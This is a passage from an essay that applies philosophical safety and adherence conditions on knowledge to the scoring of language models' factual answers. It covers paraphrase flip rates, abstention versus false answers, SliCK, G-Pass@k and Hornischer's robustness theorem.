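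The flip rates do not distinguish false answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o lost 31.9% of its initially correct answers by majority grade, GPT-4.1-mini 16.6% and GPT-4.1 11.3%. Faghih and colleagues describe these as correct answers that became incorrect, but their formula counts every question whose majority grade is anything other than "correct", including abstentions. None of their tables reports the two separately, though anyone with the grade of each answer could easily calculate them.

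*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) traced individual answers in this way through 378 cases in which small models answered under one prompt and abstained under another. The original answer had been wrong in 54.2% of these cases and right in 45.8%. The marking was strict, and only 71 of the 205 answers marked wrong had no word in common with the correct one, so the true share of lost correct answers may be higher. The split can't be carried over to GPT-4o because the models and the change of prompt were different, but it is a reason not to assume that new abstentions replace only wrong answers.

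### Why an abstention does no harm

A model that abstains forms no belief, so it has no false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a woman who might have been watching a squirrel instead of the road, in which case she would have formed no belief either. It separates close worlds that are relevant to safety from those that are not, and the world with the squirrel is irrelevant.

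The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because the woman watching the squirrel never considered whether a car was coming, whereas a model that abstains has received the question and failed to answer it. A closer parallel would be a woman who looks down the road, is dazzled by the sun and decides she can't tell. The difference doesn't affect safety, since she still has no false belief, and her caution helps make her reliable when she does form a belief. So of the flips away from a correct answer, only those to a false answer count against safety.

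A model might, however, abstain even when it has a belief about the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three models on true-or-false questions, first without and then with an extra option, "Unknown". Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions. Whether a model abstains evidently depends in part on how the question is presented, and some of these models would have answered correctly without the "Unknown" option.

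Others would presumably have answered falsely, but an answer that a model gives only when it cannot decline looks more like a guess than a belief. In any case, the tester should keep the instructions the same in every variant. Otherwise the test compares a model that is allowed to decline with one that is not, and the two arguably answer on different bases.

Treating abstentions as failures can also make a bad change look good. Faghih and colleagues had each model paraphrase questions before answering them, and reported better performance in six of seven models on a subset of SimpleQA. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the six, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but false answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model stopped abstaining on nearly a third of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.5% to 1.1% correct and from 2.4% to 21.8% false. GPT-4o was the only model that got worse by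 this measure. Its correct answers fell by 2.5 points and its false answers by 6.6 points. Someone who cares about safety would be unlikely to recommend the technique for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and might think it improved GPT-4o.

### Reworded, vague and differently wrong

Changing "June 24, 1896" to "24/6/1896" raises no question about safety, for the simpler reason that both express the same belief. A program that compared the two strings would report a flip, but graders like those in the paraphrase test mark both answers as correct, so the change doesn't affect the scores.

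Less specific answers are harder to grade. "In 1896" is true, but it doesn't answer the question. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which follows the original benchmark's scheme, defines "not attempted" as a reply that neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. In the grader's instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), if the correct answer is "120k", then "113k" is incorrect but "more than 50k" counts as not attempted. So this grade covers both replies that express no belief and replies that express a true but vague one. Mixing the two doesn't matter for safety, since neither expresses a false belief, but it means that some of GPT-4o's "abstentions" may have been true answers.

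Other graders classify answers differently. The one in *Cortex* (2026) marks an answer as incorrect if it is incomplete and as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim, so it could mark "in 1896" as incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) requires every attempted answer, even a random guess, to be graded as correct or incorrect. A grader that follows these rules may record a true belief as an error, and the model will then seem less safe than it is.

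The grade can also change while the answer stays the same. Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's automatic grader ten times on each of a set of answers, with its randomness turned up, and examined the answers whose grades varied most. In one, a model said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour by 1913, which it had calculated from a rate of three a minute. The reference answer was 200. They now give graders an explicit range for numerical answers. Requiring three of four graders to agree, as the paraphrase test did, is another way to reduce the problem.

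Their list of difficult replies also includes an apparent abstention that may contain a false claim. A question asks how many years a character called Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, and the reference answer is 7. A model replied that the series never gives the exact number. A grader may well mark this "not attempted", but if the reference is right, the reply makes a false claim about the series. That claim is a neighbouring proposition, so global safety may count it as an error even if the grader does not. Replies that name a person who never existed are also hard to classify, because it is unclear whether the belief is false or has no truth value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne counts beliefs without a truth value as errors because they are failed attempts at a true belief.

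Two different false answers get the same grade, so a model that dates Racim's birth to 1897 in one variant and 1901 in another is marked "incorrect" twice and counts as consistent. For the mathematical benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. With Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, two random variants of a problem received different grades 23% of the time but contained different answers 42% of the time. For SimpleQA they compared only grades, which makes models that are usually wrong look more stable than they are. GPT-4.1-mini had a mismatch rate of 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1, and so appeared steadier. Yet it was more likely than GPT-4.1 to fail to repeat a correct answer. Much of its apparent steadiness came from the four fifths of questions it got wrong, where it could change its answer without changing its grade.

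For judging a correct first answer this hardly matters, because any false answer in a close case counts against it, whichever one it is.

### Counting only the false answers

None of these scores isolates the flips that matter for safety. One that does is easy to construct from the same grades, and "error-only accuracy" is a convenient, though not a standard, name for it:

error-only accuracy = questions answered correctly as first asked and falsely in no variant ÷ N

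It ignores abstentions after the first answer. Correct rewordings keep the grade "correct" and so cost nothing. To see how it differs from the other scores, take three questions with ten variants each, and suppose the model answers all three correctly in the original wording:

| Grades | Average accuracy | Correct in every variant | Pairwise mismatch | Passes error-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
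| 7 correct, 3 abstentions | 0.7 | no | 0.42 | yes |
| 9 correct, 1 false | 0.9 | no | 0.18 | no |
| 1 correct, 9 abstentions | 0.1 | no | 0.18 | yes |

All-variants accuracy treats the three questions alike. Average accuracy prefers the second, which is the only one with a false answer. Pairwise mismatch makes the first question look the least stable, although the model never said anything false in reply to it, and can't tell the other two apart. Only the error-only test singles out the false answer. (Whether one false answer in ten is always fatal depends on how close that variant is and how many errors safety tolerates. The test takes the strict view, and what it measures is at most global safety.)

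Error-only accuracy can't be lower than all-variants accuracy or higher than original accuracy, so the SimpleQA results place it between 7.6% and 19.8% for GPT-4o, between 25.0% and 38.3% for GPT-4.1, and between 8.4% and 15.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 ranks first anywhere within these ranges, but the order of the other two is uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini narrowly beats GPT-4o on all-variants accuracy, the usual score. But if most of GPT-4o's lost answers became abstentions, as its totals suggest, GPT-4o would rank higher on error-only accuracy. In that case, a buyer who relied on the usual score to choose between them would pick the wrong model for work where false answers are harmful.

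The nearest published figure for a later model comes from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how many it then got wrong in at least one of five paraphrases. GPT-5 answered 54.9% of the questions in the SimpleQuestions collection correctly, and 26.0% of those answers failed in at least one paraphrase. On PopQA and TruthfulQA, 17.6% and 14.6% failed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the failure rates were all above 80%. If all of GPT-5's failures on SimpleQuestions were false answers, its error-only accuracy there was about 41%. It was higher if some were abstentions, which is possible because one failure that Yu and colleagues describe, from a smaller model, is a change from "Spanish" to "unknown".

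Their paraphrases were also much harsher. They trained a model to reword questions without changing their meaning so that the answering model would get them wrong, and suggested devices such as double negatives and archaic language. An error on such a question shows that the model can go wrong, but not that it could easily have gone wrong, and a user who asks in plain English may never write anything like it. So a quarter probably overestimates how often GPT-5's correct answers were unsafe in this respect, though five paraphrases may also have missed some errors that ordinary wordings would bring out.

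Answers look more stable when the same wording is repeated. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models five times on each of 77 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same option all five times on 95–97% of the questions. But repeating multiple-choice questions in unchanged wording is a much weaker test of stability than paraphrase.

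The distinction between errors and abstentions still matters for models of that generation. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a large database of facts, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were equally accurate, each giving acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. But Llama gave made-up answers to 30% of the questions and Gemma to 59%, because Llama abstained far more.

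### Does the silent model pass too easily?

The third question in the table of patterns is an obvious problem. A model that answers one variant correctly and abstains on the other nine gets the same full score as a model that answers all ten correctly, so it seems that a model could become safe just by abstaining.

A model that always abstains has an error-only accuracy of zero, because the measure requires a correct answer to the question as first asked. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions and was right on 0.9%, so its error-only accuracy can't exceed 0.9%. A model that answers one of ten wordings correctly and abstains on the other nine would also rarely score. If the correct answer falls at random among the ten, it will be to the original wording in only one in ten such questions. The measure depends on the original wording because the safety condition applies to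 a belief that someone actually has, and a model that abstained on the actual question has no belief there that could amount to knowledge.

A model that answers only one of the ten variants may meet the safety condition on that question without giving much evidence that it does. If it had answered all ten correctly, nine more answers could have been false and weren't. Because it abstained on those nine, its pass is almost no evidence about whether it might easily have been wrong on an eleventh variant. A tester should therefore report how many variants the model attempted along with the score.

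Many people will feel that something is still missing, and that a model which can produce a fact under only one wording in ten has too weak a hold on it to know it. Safety theorists can agree. They hold that safety is necessary for knowledge, not that it is enough, and whatever the model lacks may be a different requirement. Nozick proposed one that fits. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations*, his account of knowledge adds a fourth condition to truth, belief and sensitivity: if p were true, the person would believe it. This condition, which philosophers call adherence, can be written

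p □→ B(p)

and it concerns nearby situations in which p is still true. A person who adheres to the truth goes on believing p in those situations. (Nozick, like Sosa, rejected the reading of counterfactuals on which every true belief would pass.) One can accept adherence without sensitivity, and so without having to deny that George knows there is no demon deceiving him.

All-variants accuracy measures adherence across the variants. Racim's date of birth is the same however one asks for it, so p is true in every variant, and a model that adheres to p has to answer correctly in all of them. An abstention therefore violates adherence, just as a false answer does. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires adherence has a reason to prefer GPT-4o's 7.6% to its unknown error-only score, but they should not describe the drop in its accuracy as a loss of safety.

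The woman who might have watched the squirrel seems to fail this condition too, since a car would have been coming and she would not have believed it. Nozick avoids that result by tying his conditions to a method. If she had used the same method, looking down the road, she would have seen the car. This reply is not obviously available for the model, which processed the question with the same weights and gave no answer. On the test's broad description of a basis, the model used the same method and did not form the belief.

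Full adherence is too strict for cautious people. Imagine a birdwatcher who names a bird only when she has had a good look at it. She sees a kestrel clearly and says so. If it had turned away a second earlier, as it easily might have, she would have said she wasn't sure. It would be strange to conclude that she doesn't know it is a kestrel, or that she would have known if she had been more willing to guess. Treating a good look and a brief glimpse as different methods would avoid this conclusion, but then different wordings might also be different methods, and the model's abstentions would not count against it either. A weaker requirement, that someone keep the belief in most close cases where it is true, would be met by the model with seven correct answers and three abstentions but not by the one with nine abstentions. This requirement is probably closer to what people have in mind when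 they object to the silent model.

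## All variants or most variants: SliCK, G-Pass@k and two strengths of safety

Error-only accuracy fails a question after one false answer in ten, and Williamson's strong safety supports this if the variant that produced the false answer is a close case. Pritchard's weak safety requires a belief to be true in all of the closest cases where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the somewhat more distant ones. Whether one false answer violates his condition therefore depends on how close that variant is.

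### No risk or a small risk

Pritchard derives his two levels from an account of luck. He holds that an event is lucky for someone if it matters to them and fails to happen in many nearby worlds that start from the same conditions. Luck comes in degrees. If a sniper's bullet misses you by a centimetre, you are luckier than if it misses by a metre, because the world in which it kills you is closer. A true belief is very lucky if it is false in a very close world, and slightly lucky if it is false only in more distant ones. Pritchard thinks a slightly lucky true belief can still be knowledge.

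Williamson argues instead from the ordinary meaning of "safe". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as two inferences about someone who faces several shooters. In slightly simpler words:

- A bullet hit you. So you were not safe from bullets.
- You were safe from X's bullets, from Y's, from Z's and from everyone else's. So you were safe from bullets.

Both seem valid, and both hold if "safe" means that no bullet hits you in any close case. The actual world is close to itself, so a real hit is a hit in a close case. And if none of the shooters hits you in any close case, you are not hit in any close case. Both inferences fail if "safe" means "at small risk", say below 10%. A bullet can hit someone whose risk was only 1%. And if X, Y, Z and everyone else as a group each have an independent 5% chance of hitting you, each risk is small but the total is about 19%. Williamson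 concludes that a safe belief is one with no error in any close case, whatever the probability of error.

This is good evidence about the word "safe", but Pritchard could reply that his condition is about knowledge and only borrows the word. The inference about the shooters is harder to dismiss, because knowledge seems to work the same way, in that someone who knows each of several facts is in a position to know them all together. Suppose a model answers ten questions in the same ten formats and gets each question wrong in exactly one format, a different one for each question. It answers each question correctly 90% of the time, but it never gets all ten right in the same format. Anyone who accepts 90% as enough for knowledge has to say that the model knows each of the ten facts but is in no position to know all ten together.

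### Lottery tickets and falling marbles

Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery and believes that it will lose, simply because the odds against it are enormous. She is right, but many philosophers think she doesn't know it until she reads the result in the newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more often than tickets like hers win. Strong safety explains why, since in a few close worlds her ticket wins. Unfortunately, the explanation also covers an example of Sosa's in which someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of her apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The bag could snag on the way, though it hardly ever would, and almost everyone agrees that she knows where it will end up. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, describes the resulting dilemma. A rule that forbids all close errors denies knowledge to both women, and a rule that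 merely requires truth in most close worlds grants it to both. (Zhao calls this second rule "weak" and Pritchard's "weighed". Here "weak safety" always means Pritchard's.)

Pritchard avoids the problem by ranking errors by how much would have to change for them to occur. Lottie would win if a few coloured balls fell slightly differently, so the world in which she wins is very close. Much more would have to change for a bag to snag in a sound chute or for a misprint to get past a newspaper's editors. Zhao replies with a variation in which Lottie has chosen 13. Some hours after she forms her belief, a freak chemical effect makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine's outlet. Someone would now have to open the machine, notice the ball and fix it before she could win. Although no player has learned anything, Lottie's belief now passes Pritchard's test, as does the same belief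 of everyone else with a 13, while players without a 13 remain ignorant.

If safety is only necessary for knowledge, Pritchard can accept that Lottie's belief becomes safe and deny that she knows. But then something other than safety has to explain her ignorance, which the ranking was meant to explain. Zhao would add a condition about a person's awareness of nearby possibilities of error. The ranking is also debatable, since a glitch in a printing press may require fewer changes than seven particular balls falling into place. Zhao and Baumann also reject Pritchard's solution in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* and think the problem threatens the other current safety accounts.

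Strong safety has its own trouble with chance. According to quantum mechanics, a marble that you drop has a minute chance of passing straight through the floor. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, build an argument on this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A great many people each drop a marble, and each knows that their own marble will land on the floor.
2. By strong safety, none of these marbles passes through the floor in any close case.
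3. If there are enough marbles, the chance that at least one passes through is high.
4. Anything with a high chance of happening does happen in some close case.
5. So a marble passes through the floor in some close case, which contradicts step 2.

It would be arbitrary to say that some of these people know and others don't, and strange to say that you don't know where your marble will land because too many strangers have dropped theirs. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore consider relaxing the ban on close errors, judging closeness separately for each person or even each belief, and rejecting step 4. Williamson's view leads to rejecting step 4. He can say that a marble falling through a floor would go against a trend, so the case is distant. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* he adds that some of these problems arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.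 But his view implies that something can be very likely to happen even if it couldn't easily happen. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that this weakens the link between knowledge and danger that made safety attractive.

Relaxing the ban causes problems that are just as serious. If truth in most close worlds is enough, someone can know two things, draw the obvious conclusion from them and fail to know the conclusion. The relaxed rule also allows lucky beliefs of the kind that safety was meant to exclude. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio adapt an old example in which a pyromaniac is about to strike a dry match, of a brand that has never failed her, and believes that it will light. Friction fails to light this one, but a burst of rare radiation does. Her belief is true in most close worlds, because the match lights normally there, but it seems no less lucky than the belief of the man with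 the stopped clock.

### SliCK: how often examples bring out a fact

Researchers who score language models also have to decide whether all or only most answers must be right. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines whether teaching a model new facts makes it more prone to error. The researchers first had to establish which facts the model already knew. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes the text before it.

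They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, after ten different sets of four solved examples, which they picked at random from questions of the same type. After each set they recorded one greedy answer, which a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, and 16 answers with some randomness switched on. That makes 170 answers per fact, from which SliCK assigns one of four categories:

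| Category | Correct greedy answers (of 10) | Correct random answers (of 160) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all | any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some but not all | any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least one | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as "Known", so one correct answer in 170 is enough. They reason that a model that can produce the answer at all must have some association with the fact. This is the storage picture of knowledge again, and a fact can be "Known" in this sense without meeting any version of the safety condition. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, PaLM 2-S gave the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", after some sets of examples and "Belmopan" after others. If another set of examples counts as a close case, "Punta Gorda" fails strong safety when errors are counted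 as broadly as global safety counts them.

HighlyKnown comes closer to strong safety, since it requires all ten greedy answers to be right. It is also a little like Pritchard's rule, because it allows no errors in one group of answers and some in another. But it allows far more errors than Pritchard's rule does, since the model could get most of the 160 random answers wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also do not suggest that greedy answers belong to closer cases. They emphasize greedy answers because a model that knows a fact should predict it consistently.

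The categories predicted how the model behaved after further training. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on various mixtures of facts and tested it on others. When they stopped training at the point of best performance, it answered 95–99% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly and under 2% of the Unknown ones. The model learned Unknown facts more slowly than Known ones, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on the test. After it had been trained only on Unknown facts and had learned them all, it answered just 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly. A model can evidently answer a question correctly through ten changes of example and still get it wrong after its weights change. Changing the examples doesn't reveal this kind of fragility, though the fragility doesn't make the original answers unsafe if their basis includes the weights as they were.

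SliCK has remained in use. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming* (2025), a study of a training method that uses less compute, dropped the WeaklyKnown category and kept the other three. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used 20 sets of prompts instead of ten. In that study, ordinary further training lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 points, to roughly 80%, and caused considerably more forgetting of MaybeKnown facts. Facts that a model recalls after only some prompts thus seem more easily forgotten, which is some reason to think SliCK measures more than the quirks of particular prompts.

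### G-Pass@k: how many runs must be right

A different kind of variation comes from asking exactly the same question again with the randomness on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, did this with mathematical problems. An older score, Pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k runs is correct, which rewards a model for occasional success. Their own score, G-Pass@k, lets the tester choose what fraction τ of the k runs must be correct. If a model answers a problem n times and c of the answers are correct, its score on that problem is

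G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) × C(n−c, k−j) ÷ C(n, k), with j running from τk (rounded up) to the smaller of c and k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that, if you draw k of the n runs at random, at least a fraction τ of them are correct. The model's overall score is the average over all problems.

If a model is right in 9 runs out of 10 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five runs. If all five must be right (τ = 1), the draw must exclude the one wrong run, which leaves C(9, 5) = 126 ways, so the score is 126 ÷ 252 = 0.5. If four are enough (τ = 0.8), the draws that include the wrong run also count. There are C(9, 4) × C(1, 1) = 126 of these, so the score is 252 ÷ 252 = 1.0.

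So the same ten answers can earn half marks or full marks. Other scores are possible too, because when all k runs must be right, this model scores (10 − k) ÷ 10, which is 0.9 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 10. A follower of Williamson would want k = 10, since only that setting guarantees that the error is among the runs drawn. When k equals n, there is only one possible draw, so every problem scores either 0 or 1, and the average is the share of problems on which the model reaches the threshold. With repeated runs as the variants, that is all-variants accuracy if τ = 1 and a form of most-variants accuracy if τ is lower.

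Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems, and scored it with k = 16. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Model | Greedy answer correct | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Large | 41.6 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 48.3 |
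| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 69.5 |

OpenAI offers no setting for the randomness of o1-mini, so its figure in the first column is an average over 20 runs. Liu and colleagues state that even the lenient threshold of one half lowers the scores of all three types of model they tested, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, but their own figures for o1-mini and R1 rise at that threshold. The strict threshold lowers every score, and the drop can be severe on harder problems. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1-mini fell from 60.3% to 15.6%.

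These models are long out of date, but comparing GPT-4o with Mistral Large still shows that which model counts as more reliable can depend on the threshold. GPT-4o does better if half the runs must be right, and Mistral Large does better if three quarters or all of them must be. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) later discussed G-Pass@k alongside Pass@k and another score, Pass^k, and noted that scores of this kind assume independent runs with the same chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for repeated runs of one question but doubtful for paraphrases, since one paraphrase may be much harder for the model than another.

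### Which of the ten variants went wrong

A threshold below 1 allows a few errors, as Pritchard does, but he allows none in the closest cases. G-Pass@k draws its runs at random and weights them equally, and most-variants accuracy also weights all variants equally. To apply Pritchard's rule, a tester would have to rank the variants by closeness.

Imagine that a tester writes ten variants of a question. Two are light edits, such as "What's" for "What is", and eight are heavy rewrites with new vocabulary and a different structure. Assume for now that all ten are close cases, that the light edits are the closest, and that every wrong reply is a false answer. Model A fails one light edit, and Model B fails two heavy rewrites:

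| | Light edits correct | Heavy rewrites correct | Share correct | Strong safety | Weak safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0.9 | fails | fails |
| Model B | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.8 | fails | passes |

Model A has the higher score, and it also leads on G-Pass@5, by 0.5 to 0.22 if all five answers must be right and by 1.0 to 0.78 if four suffice. But it is less safe on Pritchard's rule, because it could go wrong if the user shortened a word. Pritchard sometimes asks for "nearly all" of the more distant cases, and Model B's six out of eight may not be enough for that. Model B would pass more clearly if it had failed two of 20 heavy rewrites. If the heavy rewrites are too remote to count as close cases, Model B passes strong safety too, and Model A still fails it.

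The published paraphrase tests cannot make this distinction. Faghih and colleagues discarded near-copies of the original question, so their majority and all-wordings figures leave out most of the lightest edits. Yu and colleagues rewarded their paraphrasing model for producing versions of a question that differed from one another. Both choices make sense for finding weaknesses that simpler tests miss, but they mean that these tests mostly cover cases where Pritchard would tolerate an occasional error and provide little evidence about cases where he would tolerate none.

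Light edits may not be the closest cases, however. "Which city is Australia's capital?" shares few words with "What is the capital of Australia?", but a user could easily have typed either. A version with a stray bracket in the middle shares nearly every word with the original, but hardly anyone would type it, so it ranks first by similarity and last by likelihood of use. Philosophers also disagree about what makes cases close. According to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, a report on John Hawthorne's survey of safety theories, they have explained closeness as objective chance, ordinary danger, the ease of going wrong and similarity between worlds, and each choice changes the theory drastically. For testing a model that answers the public's questions, likelihood of use seems the better guide, and a company with records of real questions could estimate it. The tester has to settle the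 ranking, like the variants themselves, before seeing the answers.

### More variants, lower scores

All-variants accuracy can't rise when a tester adds a variant, because a question that passes with six variants must already have passed with the first five. Most-variants accuracy can rise or fall.

Yu and colleagues found much lower failure rates with one paraphrase than with five. GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 SimpleQuestions as first asked. It then failed 9.9% of them when given one paraphrase from the larger version of their paraphrasing model, and 26.0% when given five. The number it answered correctly in every wording therefore fell from roughly 4,900 to 4,020. Qwen2.5-3B's failure rate rose from 40.1% to 86.7%, so of the 2,106 questions it first answered correctly, it answered about 280 correctly in all six wordings. These figures slightly understate how often the models fail, because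 a paraphrase that changed the meaning could not count as a failure.

If GPT-5 had an independent 9.9% chance of failing each paraphrase, it would have failed at least one of five on about 41% of the questions. The actual figure was 26%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain questions. GPT-5 probably knows some facts weakly and many others firmly, so its score would fall more slowly as paraphrases were added than if the failures were independent. It would still fall, so an all-variants score means little without the number of variants. SliCK's HighlyKnown label likewise covers two different standards, because a fact had to pass ten prompts in 2024 and 20 in the 2026 study.

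Strong safety is similar, since a belief that is true in every case within a certain distance may be false in one slightly further out. But the tester doesn't decide which cases count as close. If they add a bizarre wording and the model fails it, the score drops but the model's safety stays the same.

### Are random draws and rewordings both close cases?

SliCK's greedy answers vary with the examples in the prompt, G-Pass@k's runs vary only by chance, and the paraphrase tests vary the wording. A model's score on one kind of variation may be a poor guide to its score on the others. When sampling randomness is turned off, every run of a question gives the same answer, so G-Pass@k equals ordinary accuracy at every threshold. Turning it off would have raised GPT-4o's score for getting all 16 runs right on LiveMathBench from 22.2% to 44.8% without the model learning any mathematics, and a reworded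 problem could still have led it to a wrong answer.

A case with a different random draw is about as close as a case can be, because the question, weights and settings are the same and only a random number differs, much as only a few balls differ in the world where Lottie wins. But a language model gives nearly every possible next word some chance, including words that begin a false answer. If every possible draw is a close case, then by strong safety a model with its randomness on knows nothing, even when the chance of a false answer is one in a million. Pritchard's rule seems to have the same result, because these cases are too much like the winning ticket to count among the more distant ones. Like the marbles, the false answers add up: at those odds, a model that answers ten million questions a day will give about ten false answers. Williamson could reply that a one-in-a-million answer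 bucks a trend and so belongs to a distant case. That reply is harder to make about an answer that comes up in one run out of ten. Operators can also have the system discard the least probable words before each draw, which removes most of the one-in-a-million cases.

One might also deny that a rare false answer expresses a belief. Someone who knows that the capital is Canberra may say "Sydney" by a slip of the tongue, without believing it. If the model strongly favours "Canberra" and the random draw produces "Sydney", that looks more like a slip than a false belief. This explanation is less plausible if "Sydney" comes up in a third of the runs, and it doesn't apply to a greedy answer to a reworded question, which involves no random draw. For rewordings, the doubt is instead whether the reworded case is close enough to the original to count against safety.

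A tester could reduce both doubts by adapting SliCK's design, replacing its ten sets of examples with ten wordings that people really use and sampling 16 random answers to each wording. One "Sydney" among the 16 answers to a wording would probably count as a slip, and 12 as an error.

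## Hornischer's impossibility theorem on robust behaviour

A tester who has chosen the wordings and the threshold can say whether a model's answer to one question is stable. Someone who relies on the model may want a more general guarantee that every correct answer it gives is stable. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that a natural version of this guarantee can hold only for behaviour that a model shows on every input or on none. The paper, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, explicitly compares robustness in AI with the safety condition on knowledge.

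### Robustness along a chain of inputs

Hornischer's main example is a program that reads handwritten digits. He writes

M, s ⊨ φ

for "on input s, the model M shows behaviour φ", where φ might be "classifies the image as a 2". The negation, M, s ⊨ ¬φ, means only that the model doesn't show φ. The notation describes what an observer can see from outside and attributes no beliefs to the model. Robust behaviour is then

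M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if M, s′ ⊨ φ for every s′ relevantly similar to s

Two images can count as similar inputs if the distance between their pixel values is below a fixed limit ε. For language models, Hornischer suggests that two prompts could count as similar if they are synonymous.

He doesn't define trustworthy behaviour. He assumes only that it is always robust, so that if φ is trustworthy, φ → □φ holds on every input. For the simpler of his two theorems he also assumes that the realistic images are connected, meaning that one can change any of them gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. The proof is short:

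1. Suppose that φ is trustworthy and that the model shows it on s but not on s′.
2. Divide the path from s to s′ into steps shorter than ε, which gives a chain of images s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that starts at s and ends at s′.
3. The model shows φ on s₀. Since φ is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly there, and so it also shows φ on the similar image s₁.
4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂ and eventually to sₙ.
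5. But sₙ is s′, where the model doesn't show φ, so the supposition was false.

A program meets the requirement if it calls every image a 2 or never calls any image a 2, but not if it can tell a 2 from a 3. Hornischer adds that the proof doesn't depend on distances. It works for any similarity relation in which a finite chain of similar inputs links any two inputs. This matters for prompts, because nobody can change one sentence continuously into another.

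### From Ankara to Istanbul

Here is a chain of prompts, each of which a hurried reader might accept as a rewording of the one before:

| | Prompt | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Turkey? | Ankara |
| 2 | What is Turkey's capital city? | Ankara |
| 3 | What is Turkey's chief city? | unclear |
| 4 | What is Turkey's main city? | unclear |
| 5 | What is Turkey's biggest city? | Istanbul |

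Suppose a chain of near-paraphrases leads from a prompt whose correct answer is "Ankara" to one whose correct answer is different. If a model must repeat "Ankara" whenever it gets a near-paraphrase, then answering the first prompt correctly means answering the last one incorrectly. A model that answers both correctly must stop answering "Ankara" somewhere along the chain, and its last "Ankara" is then unstable.

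Step 3 of the proof still applies if the answer may change with the question and only its correctness must be stable. The step works for any property that the model's reply to a prompt either has or lacks, so "correct" can replace "Ankara". If every correct answer must have only correct answers to the prompts around it, then a single correct answer requires all the answers in the chain to be correct. A perfect model can meet this demand, but a model that is right about some prompts in a connected set and wrong about others cannot, however good it is. It is hard to say how much of a language such chains connect, but the five prompts above show that they can link questions with different answers.

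If each prompt in a chain must mean exactly the same as the one before, the last means the same as the first, so the chain never reaches a new question. Under this requirement, the Turkish chain would break between prompts 2 and 3. If each prompt only has to mean nearly the same as the one before, small differences can add up to a new question.

Whether people who label paraphrases apply the exact standard or the near one is uncertain. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) examined some 404,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, in which annotators had marked two questions as duplicates if one answer would serve for both. It found 90 pairs that annotators had marked as different although a chain of duplicates connected them. It assumed that paraphrase carries over from link to link, so it treated the 90 labels as mistakes and reversed them. Some probably were mistakes, but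 drift along a chain of near-paraphrases would produce the same pattern even if every label were right. (Ninety is a small number, though the method could find only pairs that an annotator had happened to label.)

The problem may not arise within a single test. Faghih and colleagues compared each paraphrase directly with the original question, so no variant was several steps away from it. The drift begins when we treat each paraphrase as a question with its own paraphrases, which a guarantee about every correct answer requires us to do.

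### Four principles and Fitch's lemma

One can escape the first theorem by denying that the inputs are connected. Hornischer's main theorem needs no such assumption, and it doesn't depend on any particular definition of robustness. An earlier version, in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamical systems via domains*, was about stability in general. Besides some elementary logic, the theorem uses four principles:

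- **Factivity:** □φ → φ. If the model shows φ robustly, it shows φ.
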